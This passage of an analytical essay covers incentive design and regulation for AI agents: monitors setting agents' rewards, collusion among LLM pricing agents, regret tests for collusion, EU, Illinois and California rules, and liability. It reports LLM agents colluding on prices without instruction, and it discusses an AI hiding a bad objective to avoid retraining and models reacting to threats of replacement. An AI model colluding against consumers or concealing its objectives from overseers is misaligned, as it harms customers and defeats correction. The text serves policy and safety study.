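However, the curve must slope downwards, so that a higher bias in one agent goes with a lower bias in the other. Two copies that both prefer θ + 0.2 would both choose it and, because they agree, pay no fine. Agents' biases might also follow no known curve, and the paper says the best way to couple their rewards is then an open problem.

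### Letting a weaker AI choose the rewards

A retailer might trust a small, weak model more than a strong one, even though only the strong one can repair accounts. In the paper's third scheme, the weak model monitors the strong one. The monitor has no information about what repair an account needs, but it learns the strong model's bias *b*, perhaps by reading that model's reasoning. The monitor also has a bias, *w*, so its ideal repair always exceeds the need by *w*.

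The retailer can give the monitor more or less power. It can let the monitor approve the strong agent or reject it in favour of a standard half-repair, or let it limit the size of the repairs, or let it set the strong agent's rewards. If *w* is 0.1 and every need from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the retailer's expected losses are:

| Monitor's power | Strong agent unbiased (*b* = 0) | Strong agent biased (*b* = 0.3) |
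|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the repairs | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the rewards gets exactly the repair it wants, so the retailer is always harmed by the monitor's bias but never by the strong agent's. A monitor that can only approve or reject approves the biased agent, although the retailer would lose slightly less (0.083) with the half-repair. With these numbers, if the chance that the strong agent is biased is below about 9 per cent, the retailer does best by letting the monitor only approve or reject. Above about 12 per cent, it does best by letting the monitor set the rewards. Between those values, it should let the monitor limit the repairs.

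The retailer can do even better by restricting which reward schedules the monitor may choose. It offers the monitor one schedule for each possible bias of the strong agent, designed to cancel that bias exactly. Each schedule also rewards an absurdly large repair, say 1.8, and an absurdly small one, say −0.8. The retailer sets these rewards so that the strong agent chooses one of these repairs only if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule.

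Suppose the strong agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor prefers repairs that exceed the need by 0.1. If the monitor picked the schedule for a bias of 0.2, the strong agent would make a repair of 1.8 in the tenth of accounts that need the most work, and would exceed the need by 0.1 in the rest. The monitor's expected loss would rise from 0.01 to 0.056, so it picks the schedule for 0.3, and the strong agent makes the repair the retailer wants. The retailer needs to know the strong agent's possible biases, but only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

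The monitor also has to read the strong agent's bias exactly. If an honest monitor read 0.25 instead of 0.3, the strong agent would make the absurd repair in 5 per cent of accounts. The retailer's loss would be about 0.036, compared with 0.0225 if the same monitor had set the rewards freely. I would therefore not use this menu where one absurd action could do serious damage.

Some evidence supports the general approach. Bergemann, Koh and Morris cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who had a second model criticise the acting model's work before a third assigned the training reward. The acting model then exploited flaws in the reward less often.

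### Pricing agents that collude

In all three schemes, the agents meet only once. Agents that meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish betrayal, which makes collusion easier to sustain. The clearest evidence that language models do this comes from experiments in which they set prices for competing firms.

Fish and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known of these experiments. In the design described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), GPT-4 agents set prices for two firms over 300 periods, and each agent saw the previous 100 periods and its own earlier plans. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to coordinate. Their written plans showed concern about price wars, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt altered how strongly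 they colluded.

Collusion becomes harder as the number of agents grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that three agents told to value future profits charged 36 per cent more than the competitive price, while four charged 11 per cent more and five only 3 per cent more. Mixing language models with simpler learning programs that use Q-learning prevented sustained coordination. These results suggest that a designer should use several agents of different kinds to check one another, but they don't show that two language models from different companies would be different enough.

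Replacing an agent may not restore competition. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two GPT-6-Luna agents competed in each of five markets where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93. Within 30 periods, three of the markets had settled at collusive prices, which the pilot defined as roughly $1.70 to $2.32. The other two stayed above the monopoly price. The experimenters then continued each collusive market for ten more periods in three versions:

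| Agents in the market | Periods with both prices in the collusive range |
|---|---|
| Both kept | 30 of 30 |
| One replaced | 9 of 30 |
| Both replaced | 1 of 30 |

The replacements ended the collusion by charging even more. They opened near the highest price the rules allowed, so customers were no better off. Three markets are too few to tell how often this happens.

In another pilot, five sellers could chat with one another, and their chief executive pressed them to raise margins. Only one session traded well above the competitive price of $90, at $97.13, but all five sellers asked the same price in every session. When the experimenters wiped the sellers' memories, the sellers read the public record of trades and matched the last price. A regulator that resets agents to break up collusion would also have to consider what the agents can read afterwards.

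### Testing for collusion without seeing the code

Investigators can't find incriminating messages between agents that collude without communicating, and reading a neural network's code reveals little about how it sets prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing the prices instead. A competitive seller charges whatever earns it the most given what its rivals are doing. If a seller could consistently have earned more by changing its prices while its rivals kept theirs, its prices may reflect something other than competition.

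The test measures how much more the seller could have earned. With cost *c*, a price *p* in round *t* earns *u*ₜ(*p*) = (*p* − *c*) × *x*ₜ(*p*), where *x*ₜ(*p*) is the demand at that price. Let σ be a rule that replaces each price the seller used with another, such as "charge 0.50 whenever you charged 0.60". The seller's calibrated regret over *T* rounds is

*R* = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σₜ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

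For example, suppose two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers' values for each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers instead charge 0.60 and 0.65, the first earns 0.169 per round. It would have earned 0.175 by charging 0.50, so its regret is about 0.006 per round. Its price is suspicious because it passed up that extra profit in every round.

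Because σ can replace each price separately, calibrated regret can detect collusion that a comparison with the best single price would miss. Suppose the first seller recognises buyers who will pay little and charges them 0.30, while it charges everyone else a collusive 0.66. No single price for all buyers would earn it more, but replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60 would. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, the sellers together approach an equilibrium of the one-round pricing game, so they cannot all pass the test while keeping prices above the equilibrium level.

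The regulator needs a record of each price charged, the sales at that price and the algorithm's probabilities of choosing each available price. To estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charged, the regulator gives those observations more weight. If the algorithm charged 0.50 in one round in twenty, each sale at 0.50 counts twenty times. In the 2024 version, the seller has to try every price occasionally.

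*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. If a seller never charged a certain price, the regulator assumes the highest sales at that price consistent with the data. The seller passes only if its regret is low under that assumption, so the burden of proof is on the seller. A seller that always charges 0.60 will usually fail, because the regulator has to assume that everybody would have bought at 0.55.

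### Private costs and the amount of data

The regulator usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so it sets a range of plausible costs and passes the seller if its regret is low for at least one cost in that range. In the example, a price of 0.60 is too high for a seller with a cost of 0.1, but it is what a competitive seller with a cost of 0.3 would charge if prices moved in steps of 0.05.

Hartline and colleagues show that this can happen without anyone lying about costs. In their simulation, two Q-learning sellers used their true costs and mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The test estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 for its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 for a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator that considered 0.3 plausible would have passed a seller that was charging too much. The regulator therefore has to narrow the range of plausible costs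 by investigating the industry, or require pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

The test also needs a lot of data. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k*p̄/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *p̄* the highest price, *r* the target regret, π the lowest probability with which the seller charges any price it uses, and α the acceptable chance of error. With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.01, a lowest probability of 2 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives about 43 billion rounds. A retailer with 100,000 sales conversations a year would need more than 400,000 years.

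This is a worst-case guarantee, and the simulation produced useful estimates from a million rounds. Hartline and colleagues still acknowledge that the bound is large, and they recommend the test for online markets with very frequent sales. The test can also fail a seller that is merely bad at setting prices, which they consider acceptable because good pricing algorithms are widely available.

The test should detect the kind of collusion seen in the language-model experiments. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, a firm charging the monopoly price could raise its profit by more than a fifth in a single period by cutting its price to about $1.67. A regulator with enough data would find that regret, the profit the firm gave up, without interpreting the agent's plans.

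### Mediating the choice of agents

So far, the designer has taken the agents as given and changed their rewards or audited their conduct. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening earlier, by influencing the people and companies who choose which agents to deploy, rather than the agents themselves. They treat this choice as a game, because how well one side's agent performs depends on which agent the other side picks. A mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, can restrict the choice, pay for certain choices or recommend a combination.

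The paper's main example uses existing data on language models that bargain with one another. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models, and the payoffs are the models' average results over many bargaining situations. Without restrictions, Alice picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a combined payoff of about 0.073. If the platform allows only Google's Gemini models and excludes one older version, the combined payoff rises by 11 per cent. If it also allows the older version, there is a second equilibrium in which both choose that version and do worse than with no restrictions.

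Vouchers work better. The platform recommends a pair of models, drawn at random from a distribution it has calculated, and pays only if both people follow the recommendation. The combined payoff rises by about 30 per cent, and the vouchers cost about a tenth of the original combined payoff. Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated these gains from the benchmark data, and no one has observed them on a live platform.

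A mediator can sometimes prevent a bad outcome by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two companies must choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. If both choose ordinary language, the first company gains 5 and the second gains 3. If both choose the fixed format, the first gains 3 and the second gains 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to a company that chooses ordinary language when the other does not. Ordinary language is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

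The mediator can make this promise because it sees which format each company chose. In the peer-scoring example, the designer cannot tell two true reports of "compliant" from two false ones, so it cannot promise a similar bonus for honesty. But a regulator could use mediation to make such false reports less likely, for instance by requiring a retailer to get its sales agent and monitor from different providers.

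The mediator also has to count the welfare of everyone the agents affect. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly add up the payoffs of those who deploy the agents. If the deployers are two competing phone retailers, the pair of pricing agents with the highest combined profit is the pair that colludes best, and a mediator that ignored customers would recommend it. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders as players in the game, which here would mean giving the retailers' customers their own payoff.

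## Do existing laws give providers a reason to comply?

A regulator that wants providers to pay for tests, monitors or a second supplier usually has to threaten them with a fine. If a provider cares only about money, a violation is unprofitable when the chance of detection *p* times the penalty *F* is at least as large as the gain *G*:

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of at most €300 million. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the expected fine is at most €60 million. A provider that could earn an extra €100 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests would still profit on average. To deter it, the Commission would have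 to catch at least a third of such violations, even if it always imposed the maximum fine.

The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, that is 15 per cent of a year's sales, so the Act's maximum fine is proportionally larger for small providers than for large ones. But a start-up with only €5 million in assets can't lose more than that, whatever the fine.

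"Detection" here includes everything that has to happen before a provider pays a fine. If the Commission notices half of all violations and can prove 40 per cent of those it notices, the chance of detection is 20 per cent. Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence. If compliant providers had a 5 per cent chance of paying the same fine, complying would reduce the risk of a fine by only 15 percentage points, and the fine would deter violations worth up to €45 million to the provider instead of €60 million.

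Current rules differ in what providers have to reveal, who checks it, and what honesty and evasion cost:

| | EU AI Act (most powerful models) | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider reveals | Risk framework, model reports, serious incidents | Safety practices, incidents, audit results | Nothing, unless it hires a verifier | Audit reports, to its own board |
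| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | A verifier designated by the state | An auditor the company hires |
| Cost of honesty | Tests, reports and safeguards | The audit, fees and keeping published promises | The verifier's fee | The auditor and an internal team |
| Cost of evasion | A fine, or removal from the market | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No penalty | No formal penalty |

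### Europe's powers and its staff

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how European authorities can, on paper, learn a great deal about providers and their models. A provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, when it expects a model in training to cross the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A provider that signs the voluntary Code of Practice also submits a framework for managing risks and, by the time each model goes on sale, a report on its evaluations and safeguards. The AI Office can investigate providers of these models with powers similar to those of national authorities, which can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without notice and sometimes read source code.

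The Commission can also make a provider withdraw a model, which may be a greater threat than the fine. If a quarter of the €10 billion provider's sales are in the EU, three months off the EU market would cost it about €625 million in sales, more than twice the maximum fine. But a withdrawal would hurt every business that relies on the model, so a provider might doubt that the Commission would order one.

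The Act relies heavily on providers to regulate themselves. Systems do not need approval before they go on sale, and in most cases the provider judges which risk category its system belongs to and whether the system complies. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. The phone retailer's sales agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, which cover areas such as education and justice, so most of the Act's duties would not apply to it. EU lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

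Even where a duty applies, a violation can be hard to prove. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the technical standard on accuracy provides metrics but sets no passing threshold, and that the Code lets providers choose the measures they consider appropriate. A provider with weak safeguards can argue that they were appropriate for its model, and the Commission then has to prove that they were not.

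*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) reports that a Chinese standard requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The second limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. A regulator can prove a violation by counting how many questions of each kind the model refuses.

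The AI Office also has few people to do the checking. In late 2025, it reportedly employed 125 people in six units, only two of which deal with the rules for agents. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation that evaluates a narrower set of risks, employs 30. Senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act contains no clear guidance on how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs to test models.

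For the €10 billion provider, each percentage point that better staffing adds to the chance of detection lets the fine outweigh another €3 million in gains from non-compliance. Improving detection is harder with agents, because a harmful outcome may result from the model, the tools it uses and the deployer's settings together. Providers must report a serious incident only if they can establish a causal link to their system, and the evidence may be spread across several companies.

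### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has tried to make violations more likely to be detected by requiring large providers to hire independent auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. California and New York already require developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither requires an independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out.

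According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Illinois' law requires developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to have an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. A developer's first violation can cost it at most $1 million, and later ones at most $3 million.

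These penalties are tiny for companies of this size. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the maximum penalty for a first violation deters gains of up to $200,000. The state would almost certainly notice a missing audit, but if the audit and the repairs it led to cost more than $1 million, a provider concerned only with the penalty would skip the first one. (This assumes that the state treats a missing audit as one violation.)

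Publicity may matter more. According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. If a provider with $500 million in annual revenue lost 1 per cent of its customers because of a bad report, its revenue would fall by $5 million a year.

The auditor checks whether the provider follows its own published safety framework, which gives the provider a reason to promise less. A provider that promises to test every agent for data theft before release fails the audit if it misses one, while a provider that promises only to take data theft into account can hardly fail. An audit therefore makes promises more reliable but may make them weaker, unless customers or regulators insist on strong ones.

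California has set up a voluntary scheme instead. The governor signed the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, on 9 September 2026. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. According to CIO Dive, the governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

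Under SB 813, nobody has to hire a verifier to develop or deploy AI. A provider might hire one to impress customers or to prepare for a lawsuit, since a court must treat an audit carried out to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. The verifier can charge market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

That rule prevents a provider from offering a bonus for a clean report, but a lenient verifier can still hope for repeat business. Suppose a verifier charges $500,000 a year and a satisfied client stays for five years. A critical first report would cost the verifier the remaining four years of fees, or $2 million. If the state uncovers one lenient report in ten, the verifier has a reason to be strict only if losing its designation would cost it more than $20 million. A large firm with many clients may have that much to lose, but a small one won't.

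The one-in-ten figure may also be optimistic. The state can develop procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent facts in audit reports, but the annual reports it requires from verifiers cover their methods, funding and governance, not the findings of each audit.

### A promise without a penalty

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement with no formal enforcement mechanism, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that verifies the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs.

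Without a penalty, the left side of the deterrence rule is zero, however good the auditor is. The companies may still want to avoid bad publicity or new legislation. But the threat of legislation is a weak incentive for each company, because one that breaks its promise keeps the whole gain and shares the burden of a new law with the other five.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Outsiders will find it easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time than whether it monitors its models well, but the accord does not ensure that they learn what the auditor finds.

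Existing law may penalize noncompliance in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. A company that publicly claimed to have controls it had never installed might be accused of deception, so the accord could give the government more specific claims to check.

### Private regulators under government licence

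Most of these rules leave a government short of expertise or let companies judge themselves. Hadfield and Clark instead propose regulatory markets, developing an idea from their earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would require AI companies to buy regulation from private organisations, which would set technical requirements, monitor compliance and, where authorised, collect fines. These regulators would need a licence, and to keep it they would have to meet outcome targets set by the government, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.

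Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a company could choose its private regulator and switch to another. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would ensure that all of them meet its goals. Hadfield and Clark want this competition to bring in the money and engineers that governments struggle to attract. California's scheme differs mainly in that nobody has to buy verification, and the state sets criteria for verifiers rather than results for AI systems.

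Their most detailed example concerns the risk that someone uses an AI model to make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a powerful model had to hire a licensed company to attack the model to find weaknesses. An expert group would decide whether each licensee's methods justified high confidence that the model did not help people make such weapons, and would tighten its criteria as it learned more.

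A global market could also spare companies a separate examination in every country. In another example, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups. Some inspect the training data, some test the results statistically, and one uses panels of people. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one that gives it access to the markets it wants. The company would then have a reason to choose the regulator that offered the most markets for the least effort.

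### Paying regulators to be vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay private regulators. In the model, a regulator that invests in good tests, at a cost of 1, catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time. A regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. AI companies see whether the regulator has invested before they decide how to behave. Skipping safety work lets a company develop its product faster, but it risks a disaster, and a company that is caught has to slow down.

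The government can pay a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe behaviour. Or it can use "vigilant" incentives, paying every regulator 1.2 but taking the money back from one that misses an unsafe company. Their formulas give these profits for careful regulators, which invest, and lax ones, which don't:

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
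| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safely only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail even when careful regulation would work. If companies behave safely only under a careful regulator, that regulator catches nobody and loses its investment. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to taking risks. Under vigilant incentives, the careful regulator earns 0.2 because the government pays it for deterring violations as well as for finding them.

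The vigilant payment *g* has to satisfy

*g* > *k*/(1 − *q*²),

where *k* is the extra cost of careful regulation and *q* is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If a lax regulator caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33. The chance is squared because the model has two competing companies, and a regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both when both are unsafe.

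Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that imitate their more successful peers. With vigilant incentives, many, but not all, regulators became careful in the cases where regulation was most useful. Once companies always behave safely, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators become lax and unsafe behaviour can return.

Regulators also have no reason to invest if companies will behave unsafely whatever happens. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this, since regulators then don't slow companies down when society would gain more from speed than from safety. A government regulator that always invests prevents more unsafe behaviour than the market does, but slows innovation too often. The market compares well partly because, in the basic model, a disaster harms only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues add large enough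 harms to outsiders, overregulation is no longer an important concern.

The main objection is that private regulators may compete by being lenient. The model assigns companies to regulators, while Hadfield and Clark let companies choose their regulator. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. If a lax regulator can earn an extra 0.5 in fees this way, the government's payment has to rise from just over 1 to just over 1.5.

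The government also has to discover what the regulators miss, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovered only one failure in five, a lax regulator would keep its payment 80 per cent of the time. A careful regulator would earn *g* − 1 and a lax one 0.8*g* on average, so *g* would have to exceed 5 for careful regulation to pay more. If the lax regulator also earned the extra 0.5 in fees, *g* would have to exceed 7.5. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently, and the AI Office seems to lack that capacity.

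Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would be less lenient if poor results could lose them their licences. This could work for self-driving cars, because the government can count accidents. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, where several years without an attack would reveal little about which regulators had been careful. The expert group would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, and the regulators would probably know more about those methods than the group did.

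### When the harm exceeds the provider's assets

The law can make providers pay for the harm they cause instead of setting a fine in advance. A provider that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper, and the government doesn't need to know what prevention costs.

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and $3 million of safety work would halve that chance. The work would reduce the expected harm by $5 million, so it is worth doing. A provider with assets of $10 billion would do it. But a provider with $200 million can't lose more than that, so the work reduces its expected loss by only 0.5 per cent of $200 million, or $1 million. It will skip the work and risk bankruptcy. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

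Liability gives a provider enough reason to take a precaution if

Δ × min(*H*, *A*) ≥ *c*,

where Δ is the reduction in the chance of harm, *H* the harm, *A* the provider's assets and *c* the cost of the precaution. Here the provider would need assets of at least $600 million. Difficulties of proof have a similar effect. If victims won only half their cases, even the $10 billion provider would save just $2.5 million by spending $3 million.

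This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a provider pays no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. The safety work would then free it from liability, saving it 1 per cent of its assets instead of 0.5 per cent, so assets of $300 million would be enough to make the work worthwhile. But a court would have to know what safety work the provider had done, which is the hidden-action problem again. An audit of the kind California envisages could provide some of the evidence.

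The new laws do little to help victims sue. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU Act gives citizens no right of their own to sue for violations, although they can use other EU laws. According to a synopsis on BillTrack50, Illinois's SB 315 creates no such right either. Baker Botts reports that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

Compulsory insurance could give a provider a reason to do the safety work even when its assets would not cover the damages. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion and aimed to break even would charge $10 million a year without the safety work and $5 million with it, so the provider would spend $3 million on the work to save $5 million in premiums. The insurance has to be compulsory because a provider with $200 million in assets has an expected loss of only $2 million and would not willingly pay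 $10 million for coverage.

The insurer must also be able to check the safety work. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless providers the same premium, and the provider saves $3 million by skipping the work. Insurers would therefore need auditors or have to audit providers themselves. An insurer that is too lenient pays for the resulting accidents, unlike a verifier on a fixed fee.

But an insurer's assets are limited too. A flaw in a widely used model could harm the customers of thousands of deployers at once, so the insurer can't rely on most of its clients making no claims in a given year. If the possible harm is more than the insurer could pay, it has the same reason to neglect the worst cases as the judgment-proof provider. The government then has to restrict the agent in advance or accept that nobody will pay for the harm in those cases.

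### When it pays not to test

Penalties can also discourage a provider from learning about its own agent. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its agent can copy databases to outside servers. A test would cost €1 million, and if it finds the capability, the law requires safeguards costing €20 million. If the agent has the capability but no safeguards, the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, and being caught costs the provider €100 million in total.

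The provider's cheapest option is not to test, which has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = €3 million. The expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = €7 million if it tests and complies, and €4 million if it tests and hides a bad result.

The regulator could protect whistleblowers. If 20 employees know about a hidden result and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one will. Together with the regulator's own 10 per cent, this raises the chance of detection to about 40 per cent. The regulator could also charge €5 million for failing to test, which is easy to enforce because it can see whether a test report has arrived. The table gives the provider's expected costs in millions of euros:

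| Provider's choice | Neither measure | Whistleblower protection | Penalty for not testing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Test and hide a bad result | 4 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| Test and comply | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Complying is a provider's best option only when both measures are in place. Whistleblower protection discourages hiding results, but a provider that never tests has none to hide. The penalty for not testing makes the provider test, but without whistleblower protection it hides what it finds.

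The regulator could also accept cheaper safeguards. If they cost less than about €6.7 million, the provider would test and comply without either measure. A promise not to fine providers that disclose a dangerous capability would not help here. The example includes no such fine, and the provider avoids testing because of the cost of the safeguards.

Some existing rules avoid this problem by tying duties to facts that a provider knows without testing. The EU identifies models with systemic risk mainly by how much computing was used to train them, and Illinois uses revenue to decide which providers need an audit. A provider can't escape either duty by remaining ignorant of what its agent can do. Both measures are crude, however, since a small provider's agent may be more dangerous than a large provider's.

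The incident rules are more vulnerable. A European provider has to report an incident only if it can establish a causal link between its system and the incident. This gives it a reason not to look hard for one, although it must investigate incidents once it has reported them. In California, a victim might later use a voluntary audit that found a flaw to help show that the provider knew about it, so a provider that expects an audit to find flaws may prefer not to hire a verifier.

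Both the EU and Illinois protect whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels and legal protection for employees who raise safety concerns. But with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, even a 40 per cent chance of detection deters only violations worth less than $400,000 to the provider.

A provider that has to test can still test badly. The EU's Code lets providers choose their evaluation methods, as long as they can justify them. A provider that would rather not find a dangerous capability can therefore choose methods that are unlikely to find it. Employees may notice, but a weak test is harder to report than a hidden result because the provider can defend the test as a reasonable choice. An outside tester would help, but if the provider chooses the tester, it can look for one that also prefers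 weak tests.

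## What must the designer assume, and what survives when an assumption fails?

A provider that chooses a weak test to save money is behaving as the theory predicts. But the theory also makes assumptions about what the regulated party wants, what it can do and what the designer can measure, and some of these are much more likely to hold for companies than for AI agents.

### Preferences that stay the same

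An incentive constraint compares what a party gets from honesty with what it gets from lying. The comparison predicts behaviour only if the party ranks outcomes the same way when it reports and when it acts. Recent measurements differ on how well language models meet this condition.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another. For each model and topic, they fitted a single ranking to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent.

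*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), by contrast, found evidence against the assumption that a model has one ranking and makes only random errors. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Under that assumption, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain in every combination of model and dataset tested (p < 0.01).

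*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cautions that variable choices are not necessarily irrational, because a decision-maker may hold several rankings and switch between them. Suppose a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. Each ranking is consistent, but the model picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and A over C only one-third of the time.

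The two sets of results are compatible, because a single ranking can predict most choices well even when a sensitive test shows that it does not explain all of them. For a designer, the size of the departure from a single ranking matters more than its statistical significance. Suppose an agent's gain from lying is 1, 2 or 4, depending on which of three equally likely rankings it uses. A bonus of 3 for honesty exceeds the average gain of 2.33, but the agent still lies a third of the time. The theory still holds if the designer treats each ranking as a separate type, but the bonus must then exceed 4.

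Random errors also call for a larger margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of noisy choice, an agent that is honest 73 per cent of the time at one margin is honest 95 per cent of the time if the designer triples that margin. A licence fee may also fail to deter a provider that overrates its agent, so the regulator has to rely on the exam to reject the agent.

Retraining is a problem that economists rarely face. UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that a designer can modify an AI's objective in response to what the AI does, and that an AI aware of this may want to avoid it. An agent that values its current objective would therefore have a reason to hide that the objective is bad. To get an honest report, the designer would have to compensate the agent for being retrained or promise not to use the report for retraining, but that promise may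 defeat the purpose of asking.

### Rewards that matter to the agent

Consistent preferences are of little use to a designer if offering the preferred outcome doesn't change what the agent does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models, which did not see the offer, then judged which piece of work was better.

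They also varied other parts of the prompt. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first version, leaving out ties:

| Difference between the two prompts | First version wins |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort or not | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The models did better work when urged to (second row), so the result can't be explained by their always doing their best. Consequences can matter, since the models did worse work for the causes in the last row. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse work may reflect that training rather than a calculation about rewards.

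This is some of the best evidence so far for Kolt's doubts about incentives for software. But the offers were hypothetical and concerned strangers, and the experiment didn't test whether an agent works better when offered access to a tool it needs. In the simulated workplaces described earlier, models did respond to the threat of replacement. A designer should therefore test a particular reward before relying on it. If the agent ignores the reward, the designer can still use instructions, filters that block actions, and payments to the companies that control the agent.

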